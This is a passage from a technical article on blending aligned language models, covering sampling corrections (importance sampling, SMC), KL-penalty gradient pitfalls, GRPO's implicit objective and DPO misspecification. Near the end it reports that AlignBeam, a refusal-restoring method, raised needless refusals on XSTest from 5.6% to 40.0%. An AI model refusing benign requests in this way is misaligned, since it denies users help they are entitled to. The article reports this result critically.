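When the models agree closely about every possible continuation, the coefficients are close to 1. If every coefficient is at least 0.9, averaging logits distorts the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by at most about 11%. The coefficients also approach 1 when one model has nearly all the weight. In the example with five contested tokens, changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the exact probability of *a* from 0.07 to 0.30.

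Strong disagreement is harmless if it is confined to the current token. Suppose one model nearly always refuses a request and the other nearly always complies, but they would write the same refusal after "Sorry" and the same answer after "Sure". Then all the coefficients after the first token are 1, and averaging logits is exact. Disagreement that affects every continuation equally is also harmless. If one model prefers British spelling and the other American, they may disagree throughout a response, but by about the same amount whatever the opening.

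Combining models token by token causes trouble when the models agree on what should follow one word but disagree on what should follow another. In the earlier question about combining two medicines, averaging the logits of a helpful model and a cautious one gave "Yes", "Usually" and "Ask" probabilities of 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. After "Ask", both models might continue with "a pharmacist". After "Yes", the helpful model might give instructions while the cautious one gives warnings. If the coefficients for the three words were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the exact probabilities would be 0.09, 0.38 and 0.53, and the most likely first word would change from "Usually" to "Ask". Conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness seem likely to produce such cases, because the models often have less to disagree about after a cautious opening.

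A developer can look for the problem using numbers that the program already has. At each step, z(s) is the Chernoff coefficient of the next-token distributions. For a complete response y, let L(y) be the sum of log z(s) over all its steps. The token-level product divides by z(s) at every step, whereas the whole-response mixture divides by Z only once, so

π_w(y) = q(y) · exp(L(y)) / Z.

The two distributions are identical only if L(y) is the same for every response. The normalising sum Z is the average of exp(L) over responses drawn from the token-level product, and therefore

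KL(q ‖ π_w) = log(average of exp(L)) − (average of L).

If L is roughly normally distributed, this divergence is half the variance of L. At β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 and lowers the penalised reward by 0.0125 points. A standard deviation of 3 gives a divergence of 4.5 and lowers the reward by 0.45 points.

The variance is likely to grow with length. If each token's contribution varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the divergence would be 0.25 for a response of 200 tokens and 2.5 for one of 2,000. T5 summaries are short, so DeRa's good results may not carry over to long answers. A small spread in the samples can also mislead, because the whole-response mixture may favour responses that the token-level product almost never generates, and the samples will not include them.

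## How can one sample from the whole-response mixture?

Computing the exact next-token probabilities of the whole-response mixture would require summing over every possible continuation. One can still sample from the mixture approximately by generating several responses from the token-level product and choosing one of them with suitable probabilities.

### Weighting finished responses

Importance sampling draws from a convenient distribution, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference from the intended one, called the target. Each sample receives an importance weight, which is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. (Importance weights have nothing to do with the objective weights w_i.)

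Here the target is the whole-response mixture π_w and the proposal is the token-level product q. The two are related by π_w(y) = q(y) · exp(L(y)) / Z, where L(y) is the sum of log z(s) over the steps of the response. Z is the same for every response, so the program can leave it out and use

importance weight of y = exp(L(y)) = z(s_1) · z(s_2) · z(s_3) · …

The weights come from the numbers the program already divided by at each step, so they take no extra computation. The program generates M responses and outputs one, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Responses on which the models disagreed a lot are less likely to be chosen.

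In the earlier example, two models give the opening tokens a and b equal probability, agree on everything after b and disagree about five tokens after a. A response that begins with b has an importance weight of 1, and one that begins with a has a weight of 0.6^5, or 0.078. The probability that the output begins with a depends on M:

| Responses generated (M) | Probability of a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
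| 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| Exact mixture | 0.07 |

With only one response to choose from, the result is the token-level product. The remaining error at M = 10 comes mostly from runs in which most of the responses happened to start with *a*.

The average of the importance weights is also an unbiased estimate of Z.

Rejection sampling can draw from the whole-response mixture exactly. When the objective weights are non-negative and sum to one, z(s) never exceeds 1, so the program can continue past each step with probability z(s) and otherwise restart from an empty response. It keeps the responses that reach the end. This takes 1/Z attempts per response on average, the same figure that Vieira and colleagues give for ruling out irregular token sequences in a single model. If z(s) is 0.99 at every step, a 200-token response takes about 7 attempts and a 2,000-token response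 more than 500 million. The extra attempts would be wasted, because such uniform disagreement is harmless. Importance sampling would give all these responses equal weights, and one sample would be enough.

### Why the number of samples grows exponentially

The further the target is from the proposal, the more samples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL(target ‖ proposal)) samples are necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities does not vary much under the target.

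KL(target ‖ proposal) is the average of log(target probability / proposal probability) over responses drawn from the target. A typical response from the target is therefore about exp(KL) times as likely under the target as under the proposal. Together, the typical responses have a probability near 1 under the target, so their total probability under the proposal is only about exp(−KL). With far fewer than exp(KL) draws from the proposal, the program will probably not generate any of them.

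Their simplest example, a binomial distribution, shows how length affects the number of samples needed. Suppose that at each step the proposal gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the target gives it 0.9, whatever came before. The divergence is 0.37 per step and adds up over steps. A response of twenty steps requires about 1,600 samples, and one of forty steps requires about 2.5 million.

Too few samples can produce a wrong estimate that looks reliable. A response is atypical here if its log ratio is at least 3 below the target's average. Chatterjee and Diaconis's second theorem implies that with exp(KL − 6) samples, about 400 times too few, there is at least a 95% chance that every sample is atypical. The program would then estimate that the target consists entirely of atypical responses, and their weights might look even because the sample contains no typical responses to compare them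 with.

For the token-level product, the last section's approximation, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, gives a rough idea of the cost. The divergence is then the same in both directions, so it determines both the number of samples and the penalised score that the token-level product loses:

| Tokens in the response | KL divergence | Score lost at β = 0.1 | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
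| 800 | 1 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 0.50 | 150 |
| 8,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 22,000 |

The potential gain from correcting the token-level product grows in proportion to the response length, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because at 8,000 tokens the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 90 in the number of samples.

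The two directions of the divergence can also differ. In the example with a and b, the loss depends on KL(q ‖ π_w), which keeps growing with the number of contested tokens. The number of samples needed to repair the loss depends on KL(π_w ‖ q). This never exceeds log 2, because the proposal begins with the better token half the time, so a few samples can repair even a large loss.

A more traditional rule for choosing the number of samples uses the variance of the weights, or equivalently the χ² divergence, an average of squared differences between two distributions. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that accuracy is guaranteed if the number of samples is much larger than 1 + χ². This rule can be far too cautious. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) is never larger than 1 + χ², and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. The variance rule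 would square each number of samples in the table above.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling applies its corrections only after the responses are complete. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that this wastes computation, because a program can often tell much earlier that a response is going badly. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) weights the responses while it generates them, drops those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. In the version that Chan and colleagues use to combine models, with the token-level product as the proposal, it works as follows:

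1. The program starts with M empty responses, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. It runs every model on each unfinished particle and draws the next token from the token-level product.
3. It multiplies the particle's weight by z(s), where s is the text before the new token.
4. It computes the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). This is M if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if a single particle has nearly all the weight.
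5. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, such as 0.9 · M, it resamples: it draws M particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. It then gives each of them the average of the old weights.
6. It returns to step 2 until every particle has ended, and then outputs one with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose three particles in the earlier example have drawn a, a and b as their first tokens. The models agreed on the first step, so the weights are still 1. Each later token multiplies the weights of the two particles that began with a by 0.6 and leaves the weight of the one that began with b unchanged.

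| | Particle 1 (a) | Particle 2 (a) | Particle 3 (b) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after one token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight after two tokens | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.81 |
| Weight after three tokens | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 2.35 |
| Probability in each draw | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | |

The threshold is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the program resamples after the third token. If it draws particle 2 once and particle 3 twice, two of the three particles begin with b. All three particles then have a weight of 1.72 / 3, or 0.57. The two copies of particle 3 are identical but will usually diverge, because the program draws their next tokens separately.

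Without step 5, SMC is ordinary importance sampling. As the number of particles grows, the output converges to the whole-response mixture. The program can't show the user a response while generating it, because it might still drop that particle.

### Anticipating disagreement

Partway through a response, a particle's weight reflects only the disagreement so far. In the example, SMC gives a and b equal weight after the first token, although a leads to trouble and b does not. Twisted SMC adds a twist, a function that estimates how the rest of the response will go. According to *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which uses SMC to make small models produce particular grammatical constructions, the twist that minimises the variance of the weights is the expected final score given the text so far. This usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly,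 so developers design an approximation by hand or train one.

For a mixture of models, the ideal twist is the expected product of the remaining z(s), which equals the Chernoff coefficient of the continuations. Hunt and colleagues trained a network to estimate this same quantity for their robots. In the example with five contested tokens, the twist would reduce the weight of a to 0.078 right after the first token, and resampling would replace most particles that begin with a before the program did any more computation on them.

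A bad twist makes sampling less efficient, but it doesn't change the target. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) explains that this is because the intermediate estimates cancel, so a finished particle has its ordinary importance weight. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the estimate of Z is unbiased for any intermediate targets, as long as the final target is correct. They train their twists by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell samples of the target from other samples. They also derive upper and lower bounds on log Z to measure how good the samples are.

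Chan and colleagues trace SMC steering of language models to a 2023 workshop paper by Lew and colleagues, which also contains the original version of the test with physicists and authors. Most of this research combines one language model with a constraint. Loula and colleagues, for example, multiply a model's probabilities by scores for correct syntax and meaning. Chan and colleagues instead apply SMC to a mixture of several models' distributions.

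### Tests on tasks with right answers

Chan and colleagues tested SMC with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). They combined either two prompts for one model or two models with one prompt, using equal weights, ten particles and five repetitions. The first version of the paper covers three tasks, with 100 examples each: writing data in a required format (JSON), sorting words alphabetically, and turning questions into database queries. They measured expected accuracy, the probability that the blend gives a correct answer. The table shows results in per cent for two prompts combined with SMC. "Minimum" is the blend that uses the lowest probability any member gives to a response.

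| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Averaging | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, Llama | 86.3 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| JSON, Phi | 83.5 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| JSON, Qwen | 95.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| Sorting, Llama | 38.6 | 37.4 | 40.9 | 42.3 |
| Sorting, Phi | 27.7 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 28.2 |
| Sorting, Qwen | 13.9 | 9.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Queries, Llama | 38.4 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 41.9 |
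| Queries, Phi | 34.5 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Queries, Qwen | 53.6 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 51.2 |

The product beats averaging in every row. It also beats the better prompt in six rows, and the minimum does so in seven, by up to about four points. The failures are mostly on database queries with Phi and Qwen, where one prompt is much better than the other. The gains came mainly from examples where both prompts were moderately successful. The revised version reports somewhat different figures, such as 56.4 instead of 51.2 for the minimum with Qwen on queries, so small differences in the table do not mean much.

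Combining different models worked on some tasks. Qwen and Llama together reached 55.5% on queries, compared with 53.6% for Qwen with its better prompt. On JSON, the best pair of models reached 92.6%, below Qwen alone.

The revised version adds school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). Consensus-seeking blends and closer approximation of the mixture helped on every task except MMLU. When an answer is a single letter, there are no later tokens on which the models could differ, so the token-level product and the whole-response mixture are almost the same.

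An arithmetic mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, which limits the results in the averaging column. The two Llama prompts scored 38.6% and 36.5% on sorting, so an equal-weight mixture should score 37.6%, and SMC gave 37.4%. This limit applies only to averaging the probabilities of whole responses. Averaging next-token probabilities reached 41.2% in the same test, though with a margin of error of 6.5 points.

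### Did closer approximation help?

The evidence that SMC beats token-level combination is weaker than the evidence that products beat averages. The revised version shows the gain for Phi on sorting described earlier. In the first version, however, the token-level product scored slightly higher than SMC when both used Llama, at 43.2% against 40.9% on sorting and 43.6% against 41.7% on queries. The margins of error for the token-level results were between 3 and 6 points, so these differences don't show which method is better.

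Chan and colleagues also checked whether better approximations went with better answers to the same question. They measured approximation quality by the estimate of log Z, which tends to be higher when the samples are closer to the target. For the product, the average rank correlation with accuracy was positive for all three models on all three tasks, but it ranged from only 0.03 to 0.31, and six of the nine values were statistically significant. For averaging, the correlations were close to zero, as expected given the ceiling.

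Resampling had almost no effect on accuracy. When Chan and colleagues varied the resampling threshold for the minimum blend, including a setting that never resamples, accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. They conclude that the improvement came mainly from the importance weights. For outputs of this length, a developer could apparently generate ten complete responses and choose one by weight, without resampling during generation.

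*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) found even less benefit. It multiplies the probabilities that one model, Qwen3-8B, gives an answer after several separate chains of reasoning. With four chains and eight particles on a set of programming problems, the sampler resampled an average of 2.74 times per problem, so the weights differed. But the correction mostly changed the answers' surface form rather than how well they solved the task, and the paper kept the token-level product as its main method.

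The extra computation is considerable. Chan and colleagues report the average time in seconds for one JSON example:

| | Llama | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 0.76 | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Token-level combination | 2.34 | 3.84 | 2.96 |
| SMC, 10 particles | 15.24 | 23.27 | 18.89 |
| SMC, 25 particles | 32.88 | 59.90 | 45.64 |
| SMC, 75 particles | 104.30 | 167.59 | 124.50 |

Sampling with ten particles takes six to seven times as long as token-level combination and 16 to 24 times as long as sampling from a single model. A byte-by-byte version, which can combine models with different vocabularies, took 48 to 167 seconds with ten particles. Better batching would reduce these times.

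These experiments combine prompts or general-purpose models, not policies tuned for separate rewards, and their tasks have short outputs and a single standard of correctness. A helpful model and a harmless one may disagree more, and over longer responses, which would make the correction more valuable but also require more particles. The theory predicts a higher value of the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, so a proper test would compare that score, rather than accuracy, for the token-level product and for SMC with increasing numbers of particles.

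## Which assumptions fail for real aligned models, and how much does it matter?

The theorem about geometric mixtures assumes that the models share a reference model and a penalty strength β, and that each has reached the exact optimum for its reward. Models that people download and combine rarely meet all three conditions. How much this matters depends on each model's implicit reward, β log(π_i/π_ref), because a blend adds up these rewards.

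If a model's implicit reward is the intended reward times some positive number, the blend is still optimal for a weighted sum of the intended rewards, but with different weights. A developer who sets the weights by looking at the results will correct for this without noticing. If the number varies between prompts, the effective weights vary too. If the implicit reward differs from the intended one by more than scale, the blend may not be optimal for any weighted sum of the intended rewards, however the developer sets the weights.

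### Unequal penalty strengths

Suppose all the models started from the same reference, but developers trained each π_i with its own penalty strength β_i. The intended reward is then β_i log(π_i/π_ref) plus a constant. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy, with a target penalty strength β, gives

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−S) · Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i β_i/β), where S = Σ_i w_i β_i/β.

For example, with β_1 = 0.1, β_2 = 0.05, a target β of 0.1 and equal weights on the rewards, the exponents are 0.5 for the first model, 0.25 for the second and 0.25 for the reference. The second model has a smaller exponent than the first because, under its weaker penalty, the same reward moved it twice as far from the reference.

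A developer who ignores the difference in penalty strength and uses exponents of 0.5 and 0.5 multiplies the rewards by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and 0.5/0.05 = 10. That blend is the exact optimum for weights of 1/3 and 2/3 with a penalty strength of 1/15, or about 0.067. The balance between the two rewards is off by a factor of two, but the result is still a proper compromise between them.

The correction normally requires running the reference model as well. A developer who does not need a particular β can avoid this by setting β to the weighted average Σ_i w_i β_i, here 0.075, which makes S equal to 1 and removes the reference from the formula. The exponents are then 2/3 and 1/3. A β below that average gives the reference a negative exponent, which magnifies training errors in the same way as DeRa with λ above 1.

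Doubling every score from a reward model has the same effect as halving β, so knowing the β values is not quite enough. Two models trained with β = 0.1 can still be mismatched if one reward ranges from −1 to 1 and the other from −10 to 10.

### Different reference models

Now let β be the same for every model, but let each one have its own reference, ρ_i. Each π_i is proportional to ρ_i · exp(R_i/β), so

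Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) ∝ [Π_i ρ_i(y)^(w_i)] · exp(Σ_i w_i R_i(y)/β).

The bracket is a geometric mixture of the references. According to *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, this policy is the exact optimum for the weighted reward minus β Σ_i w_i KL(π‖ρ_i), which penalises divergence from every reference. An earlier method optimised only a lower bound on that objective and so obtained a harmonic mean of the references.

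The weights on the rewards are therefore correct, but the same weights also blend the references. Suppose the first reference writes formally 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and neither reward depends on formality. The blend writes formally 61% of the time when the first model's weight is 0.2, 75% when it is 0.5 and 85% when it is 0.8, so a user who asks for more of the first objective also gets more formal prose.

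For the blend to produce a response often, the response must also be reasonably likely under every reference model. If one model was trained from a reference that almost never writes French, the blend will rarely answer in French, even if both rewards are higher for French answers.

A developer who wants to stay close to one particular reference π_0 can use π_0 · Π_i (π_i/ρ_i)^(w_i), which divides each aligned model's distribution by that of its own reference. With two objectives, this takes five models, or four if π_0 is one of the two references. It also applies each implicit reward to text unlike the text it was learned on, where the theorem does not guarantee that the reward is accurate.

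### Models that stop short of the optimum

Real training only approaches the optimum. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss for multi-objective decoding. Let p_i be the exact optimum for R_i and π_i the model that training produced. L is the largest difference between log p_i(y) and log π_i(y), over all objectives and all responses. C is an upper limit on how far the models are from the reference, measured by KL(π_ref‖π_i) and KL(π_ref‖p_i). Then

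V* − V ≤ 2 · exp(C) · L,

where V* − V is the KL divergence from the blend of the trained models to the ideal blend. Multiplying it by β gives the loss in penalised reward.

The bound is very loose for long responses. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token can reach L = 5 over 500 tokens. The bound is then 10, or 1 point of reward at β = 0.1, even if C = 0, which would mean that tuning changed nothing. With C = 3, it is about 200. Shi and colleagues also bound the calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model gives to responses and the true ones. With L = 5 and C = 0, that bound is 8.9, although a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

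Shi and colleagues argue that C should be small because the KL penalty and early stopping both keep models near the reference. But C refers to complete responses and grows with their length. Early stopping also makes L larger, because it leaves the model further from its optimum.

The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. Let e(y) be the weighted average of the models' errors, Σ_i w_i [log π_i(y) − log p_i(y)], which lies between −L and L. The blend of the trained models is the ideal blend multiplied by exp(e(y)) and rescaled. Rescaling changes the log-probabilities by at most L, so those of the two blends differ by at most 2L, and the KL divergence between the blends is also at most 2L. Dropping exp(C) removes the largest source of looseness in the bound, although the bound is still 10 when L = 5.

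A typical loss should be much smaller than either bound. For moderate errors, the divergence is roughly half the variance of e(y). If token errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance over 500 tokens is 0.05 and the divergence is about 0.025. At β = 0.1, the loss is about 0.0025 points of reward. Errors that are the same for every response cancel in the rescaling, and errors in different models partly cancel.

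Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose flawed training has added 0.01 to the log-probability of each token in long answers, so that longer responses gain more. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, e(y) has a standard deviation of 2. The loss is then about 0.2 points, 80 times as much as before, even though the errors per token are the same size.

Early stopping may do less harm than its effect on L suggests. In an idealised form of training, each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηR), where η is a small step size, and then rescales. After t updates without a penalty, the policy is π_ref · exp(tηR), rescaled, which is the optimum for a penalty strength β of 1/(tη). Stopping a run halfway would then be equivalent to doubling β, and the correction for unequal penalty strengths would apply. Ordinary gradient training of a neural network does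 not follow this path exactly, because changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

Anyone with access to the reward model can check how closely a trained model matches the theory. Plotting log(π_i/π_ref) against R_i for several responses to the same prompt should give a straight line with slope 1/β_i. If a one-point difference in reward corresponds to a difference of 8 in the log-ratio, the effective β is 0.125, even if the developer trained with a different value. Scatter around the line is the error e(y) for a single model. If the line bends, no single weight can correct the mismatch with the theory.

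### What if the network cannot express the reward?

DPO models may not match the theory, even though DPO gets its training formula from the closed-form optimum. The derivation assumes that the network can represent every possible distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that a real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response.

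They prove that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the network can represent. The measure of closeness weights each pair of responses by how often it is compared in the training data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the annotators saw, even with unlimited data and no labelling mistakes.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one parameter θ, which gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to make the first more likely than the third. This also lowers the probability of the second response, the best one. The results for β = 1 are as follows.

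| | Response 1 (reward 1) | Response 2 (reward 2) | Response 3 (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Best penalised score with one parameter | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| Best penalised score without restriction | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.58 |

DPO leaves the model worse than the reference. Maximising the penalised reward directly, as PPO tries to do, avoids this. Gopalan and colleagues note that the average reward then cannot fall. But the third row does not match the closed form either, because the worst response is more likely there than the second best. So a limited network can violate the theorem's premise whichever algorithm is used to train it.

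The guarantee does not hold under this kind of error. In the DPO row, the implicit rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and no positive multiple of them is close to 1, 2 and 0. A blend that includes this model will rank the best response as the worst, and giving the model more weight makes this error larger.

A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and large language models are much more flexible. But Gopalan and colleagues have some evidence that the problem is not confined to toy examples. Their modified method, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the training loss to bring its solution closer to that of reward-based training. On real language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

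### Penalties with the wrong gradient

PPO and related algorithms can miss the optimum for a more mundane reason, which is that some widely used code does not apply the KL penalty correctly. The exact penalty is a sum over all responses, so programs estimate it from the tokens they sample. Let r be the probability of a sampled token under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. Two common estimates are

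K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

Both estimates have the right average, because r itself averages 1. K3 varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it. But training depends on the gradient, the direction in which the penalty pushes the network's parameters, and an estimate with the right average can still push them in the wrong direction.

If a program puts K1 directly into the training loss and differentiates it, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty only adds noise. This happens because the reference model's probabilities are fixed and the average gradient of log π under π is zero, since probabilities sum to one. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports mistakes of this type in several open-source projects and papers. Some code also ignores a token's effect on later penalties, much as averaging logits ignores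 later disagreement.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, using responses sampled from the current policy.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Subtracted from the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Added to the loss | No (zero) | Unstable |
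| K3 | Subtracted from the reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Added to the loss | No | Stable |

The arrangement with the correct gradient produced better models in mathematics and on college questions in physics, chemistry and biology. PPO for human feedback subtracts the penalty from the reward, so with K1 it optimizes the objective that the theorem assumes. None of the four arrangements has a correct gradient when the responses come from an older copy of the policy, which happens when sampling and training run separately to save time.

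The last row of the table is the most worrying because nothing visibly goes wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, uses this arrangement. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), instead of reverse KL. Half the squared log-ratio, known as K2, is a poor estimate of the divergence, but it gives the correct reverse-KL gradient at each token.

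### What GRPO models converge to

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this training settles if it runs to completion. (They call the penalty "reverse KL", but they mean the divergence that is called forward KL here.) For large groups, every response that keeps some probability satisfies

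π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)), where a(y) = (R(y) − average reward) / (β · standard deviation of the reward).

The closed form for reverse KL would have an exponential in place of 1/(1 − a), so GRPO models do not satisfy the theorem's premise. This matters less for many of them because GRPO is mostly used where a program can check the answer, and the reward is then 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. All correct responses to a prompt therefore have the same a(y), and so do all incorrect ones. The policy raises the odds of a correct answer by a single factor, as an optimal policy under reverse KL does, although the size of the factor is different.

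When β is small, the factor works out at about 1/(β² q(1 − q)), where q is the reference model's probability of answering correctly. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04 as the default β in a popular training library. With that value:

| Reference answers correctly | Odds multiplied by | Effective β |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 63,000 | 0.090 |
| 50% of the time | 2,500 | 0.128 |
| 90% of the time | 6,900 | 0.113 |

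Under the closed form, the factor would be exp(25) for every prompt. The effective β is two to three times the nominal β, and it varies by a factor of about 1.4 between these prompts. If a developer blends this model equally with another whose β really is 0.1, the effective weight on correctness would be 44% on questions the reference model gets right half the time and 52% on those it almost always gets wrong. Most users would not notice this difference.

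Rewards with more than two levels are a different matter, because 1/(1 − a) and exp(a) have different shapes.

| a(y) | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's factor, 1/(1 − a) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Closed form, exp(a) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

GRPO leaves bad responses more probability than the usual objective does, and favours the very best ones more strongly. In a blend, its implicit reward would therefore understate the difference between a terrible response and a poor one, and exaggerate the difference between a good one and an excellent one. For an objective such as harmlessness, this is the opposite of what is needed, because the main point is to avoid terrible responses. Vojnovic and Yun show that multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, and no longer dividing by the standard deviation, restores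 the usual objective. For existing models, the remedy is to combine them with a different formula that matches the forward-KL penalty.

### Training without a penalty

A developer can also set β to zero, as Shah and colleagues did in some runs for comparison. Using the K1 estimator of the KL divergence in the loss has the same effect. The optimal policy then gives all its probability to the responses with the highest reward, and the models no longer contain any information about the other responses.

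Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses scored on two objectives. The first has rewards of 1 and −1, the second −1 and 1, the third 0 and 0, and the fourth 0.5 and 0.5. One specialist always gives the first response and the other always gives the second, although the fourth is the best compromise. If the third and fourth responses swapped rewards, the third would become the best compromise, but the specialists would stay the same. So no method that uses only the specialists can find the best compromise in both cases. The geometric mixture is also undefined here, since every response has zero probability under at least one model.

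Real training never gets that far, because softmax probabilities stay above zero and the run ends. In the idealised training described earlier, a model trained without a penalty is the optimum for some β that depends on the number of updates. If real training behaved like this, the developer could measure the effective β and correct for it. But a penalty also keeps equally good responses in the same proportions as in the reference, and nothing else in the objective does. If a problem has three valid solutions, one run might nearly always give the first and another run the second. Blending the two models would then give this chance difference the same effect as a strong difference between their objectives.

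### Models tuned by imitation

Many models were trained without a reward, using supervised fine-tuning to imitate example responses. The coding model in the TÜLU experiments is one of these. Shi and colleagues justify including it by assuming that imitation implicitly optimises some reward under a reverse KL penalty.

The assumption is mathematically harmless, since every model is optimal for its own implicit reward, but that reward may measure more than quality. If a model imitates its training examples perfectly, its distribution is the distribution D of the examples, and its implicit reward is β log(D/π_ref). This reward is high for responses that are more common in the examples than in the reference model's output. It may correlate with quality, but it also reflects every habit of the people who wrote the examples. If they opened with "Certainly" four times as often as the reference model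 does, that opening adds β log 4 ≈ 1.39β to a response's reward, even if no reader prefers it.

Imitation training also has no β to set the scale, so a weight of 0.5 on a model trained this way has no fixed meaning, and the developer has to find a suitable weight by experiment.

The result for several references offers a more natural reading, with no need for an imaginary reward. Suppose a blend gives weight w to the imitation model D and 1 − w to a model π_1 tuned on the reward R_1. It is proportional to

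D(y)^w · π_ref(y)^(1−w) · exp((1 − w) R_1(y)/β).

This is the optimal policy for the reward (1 − w)R_1 with two references, D and π_ref. The imitation model keeps the blend close to the way the example writers answer. Raising w strengthens this effect and weakens the reward. This seems to match what people want from a coding specialist in a blend, which is code that looks like good programmers' code.

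### Different vocabularies

Adding logits requires a shared vocabulary, and models from different companies usually split text into tokens differently. One solution is to convert each model's predictions to a common alphabet. Chan and colleagues use bytes, the units in which computers store text, with about one byte per letter in English. Suppose a model gives the next tokens "cat", "car" and "dog" probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The next byte is then "c" with probability 0.5, and after "ca" it is "t" with probability 0.6. A full calculation would also include every other way to split the same letters into tokens, such as "c" followed by "at". Long texts can be split in too many ways to include them all, so the program keeps only the most probable ones.

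The theorem still holds after this conversion, because the probability of a complete text does not depend on how the text is divided. Models with different vocabularies nearly always have different references too, so the blend will still mix their starting points. The main drawback is speed, because the program has to take a step for each byte, and a text usually has several times as many bytes as tokens.

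Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed a faster method called AlignBeam, which uses a small, safe model to restore refusals in a specialist model that has lost them. At each step, AlignBeam converts each of the safe model's 50 most likely tokens to text and splits that text using the specialist's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, its new score is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. Otherwise AlignBeam drops it, which happens to about 12% of the safe model's tokens when the models come from different families and under 2% when they share a vocabulary.

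Mixing usually covers only the first six tokens, and the specialist generates the rest alone. By default the program writes three versions, and another language model picks the safest. Across five specialists and base models, the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. About half of this gain remained when Chawla and colleagues replaced the safe model with an untuned one of the same size, because the program still chose the safest of several versions.

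Writing three versions takes about five times as long as running the specialist alone, and writing one takes about twice as long. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for both a mathematics model and a medical model, although the medical model started at only 13.1%. Excessive caution was a bigger problem. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest, a test for needless refusals, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

AlignBeam is not a geometric mixture, so the theorem does not cover it. It averages probabilities within the translated list and excludes every token outside it, so the safe model can completely rule out any token during the first few tokens. Multiplying probabilities translated across vocabularies in this way would be risky, because a token without an exact counterpart would get zero probability and be excluded because of its spelling.

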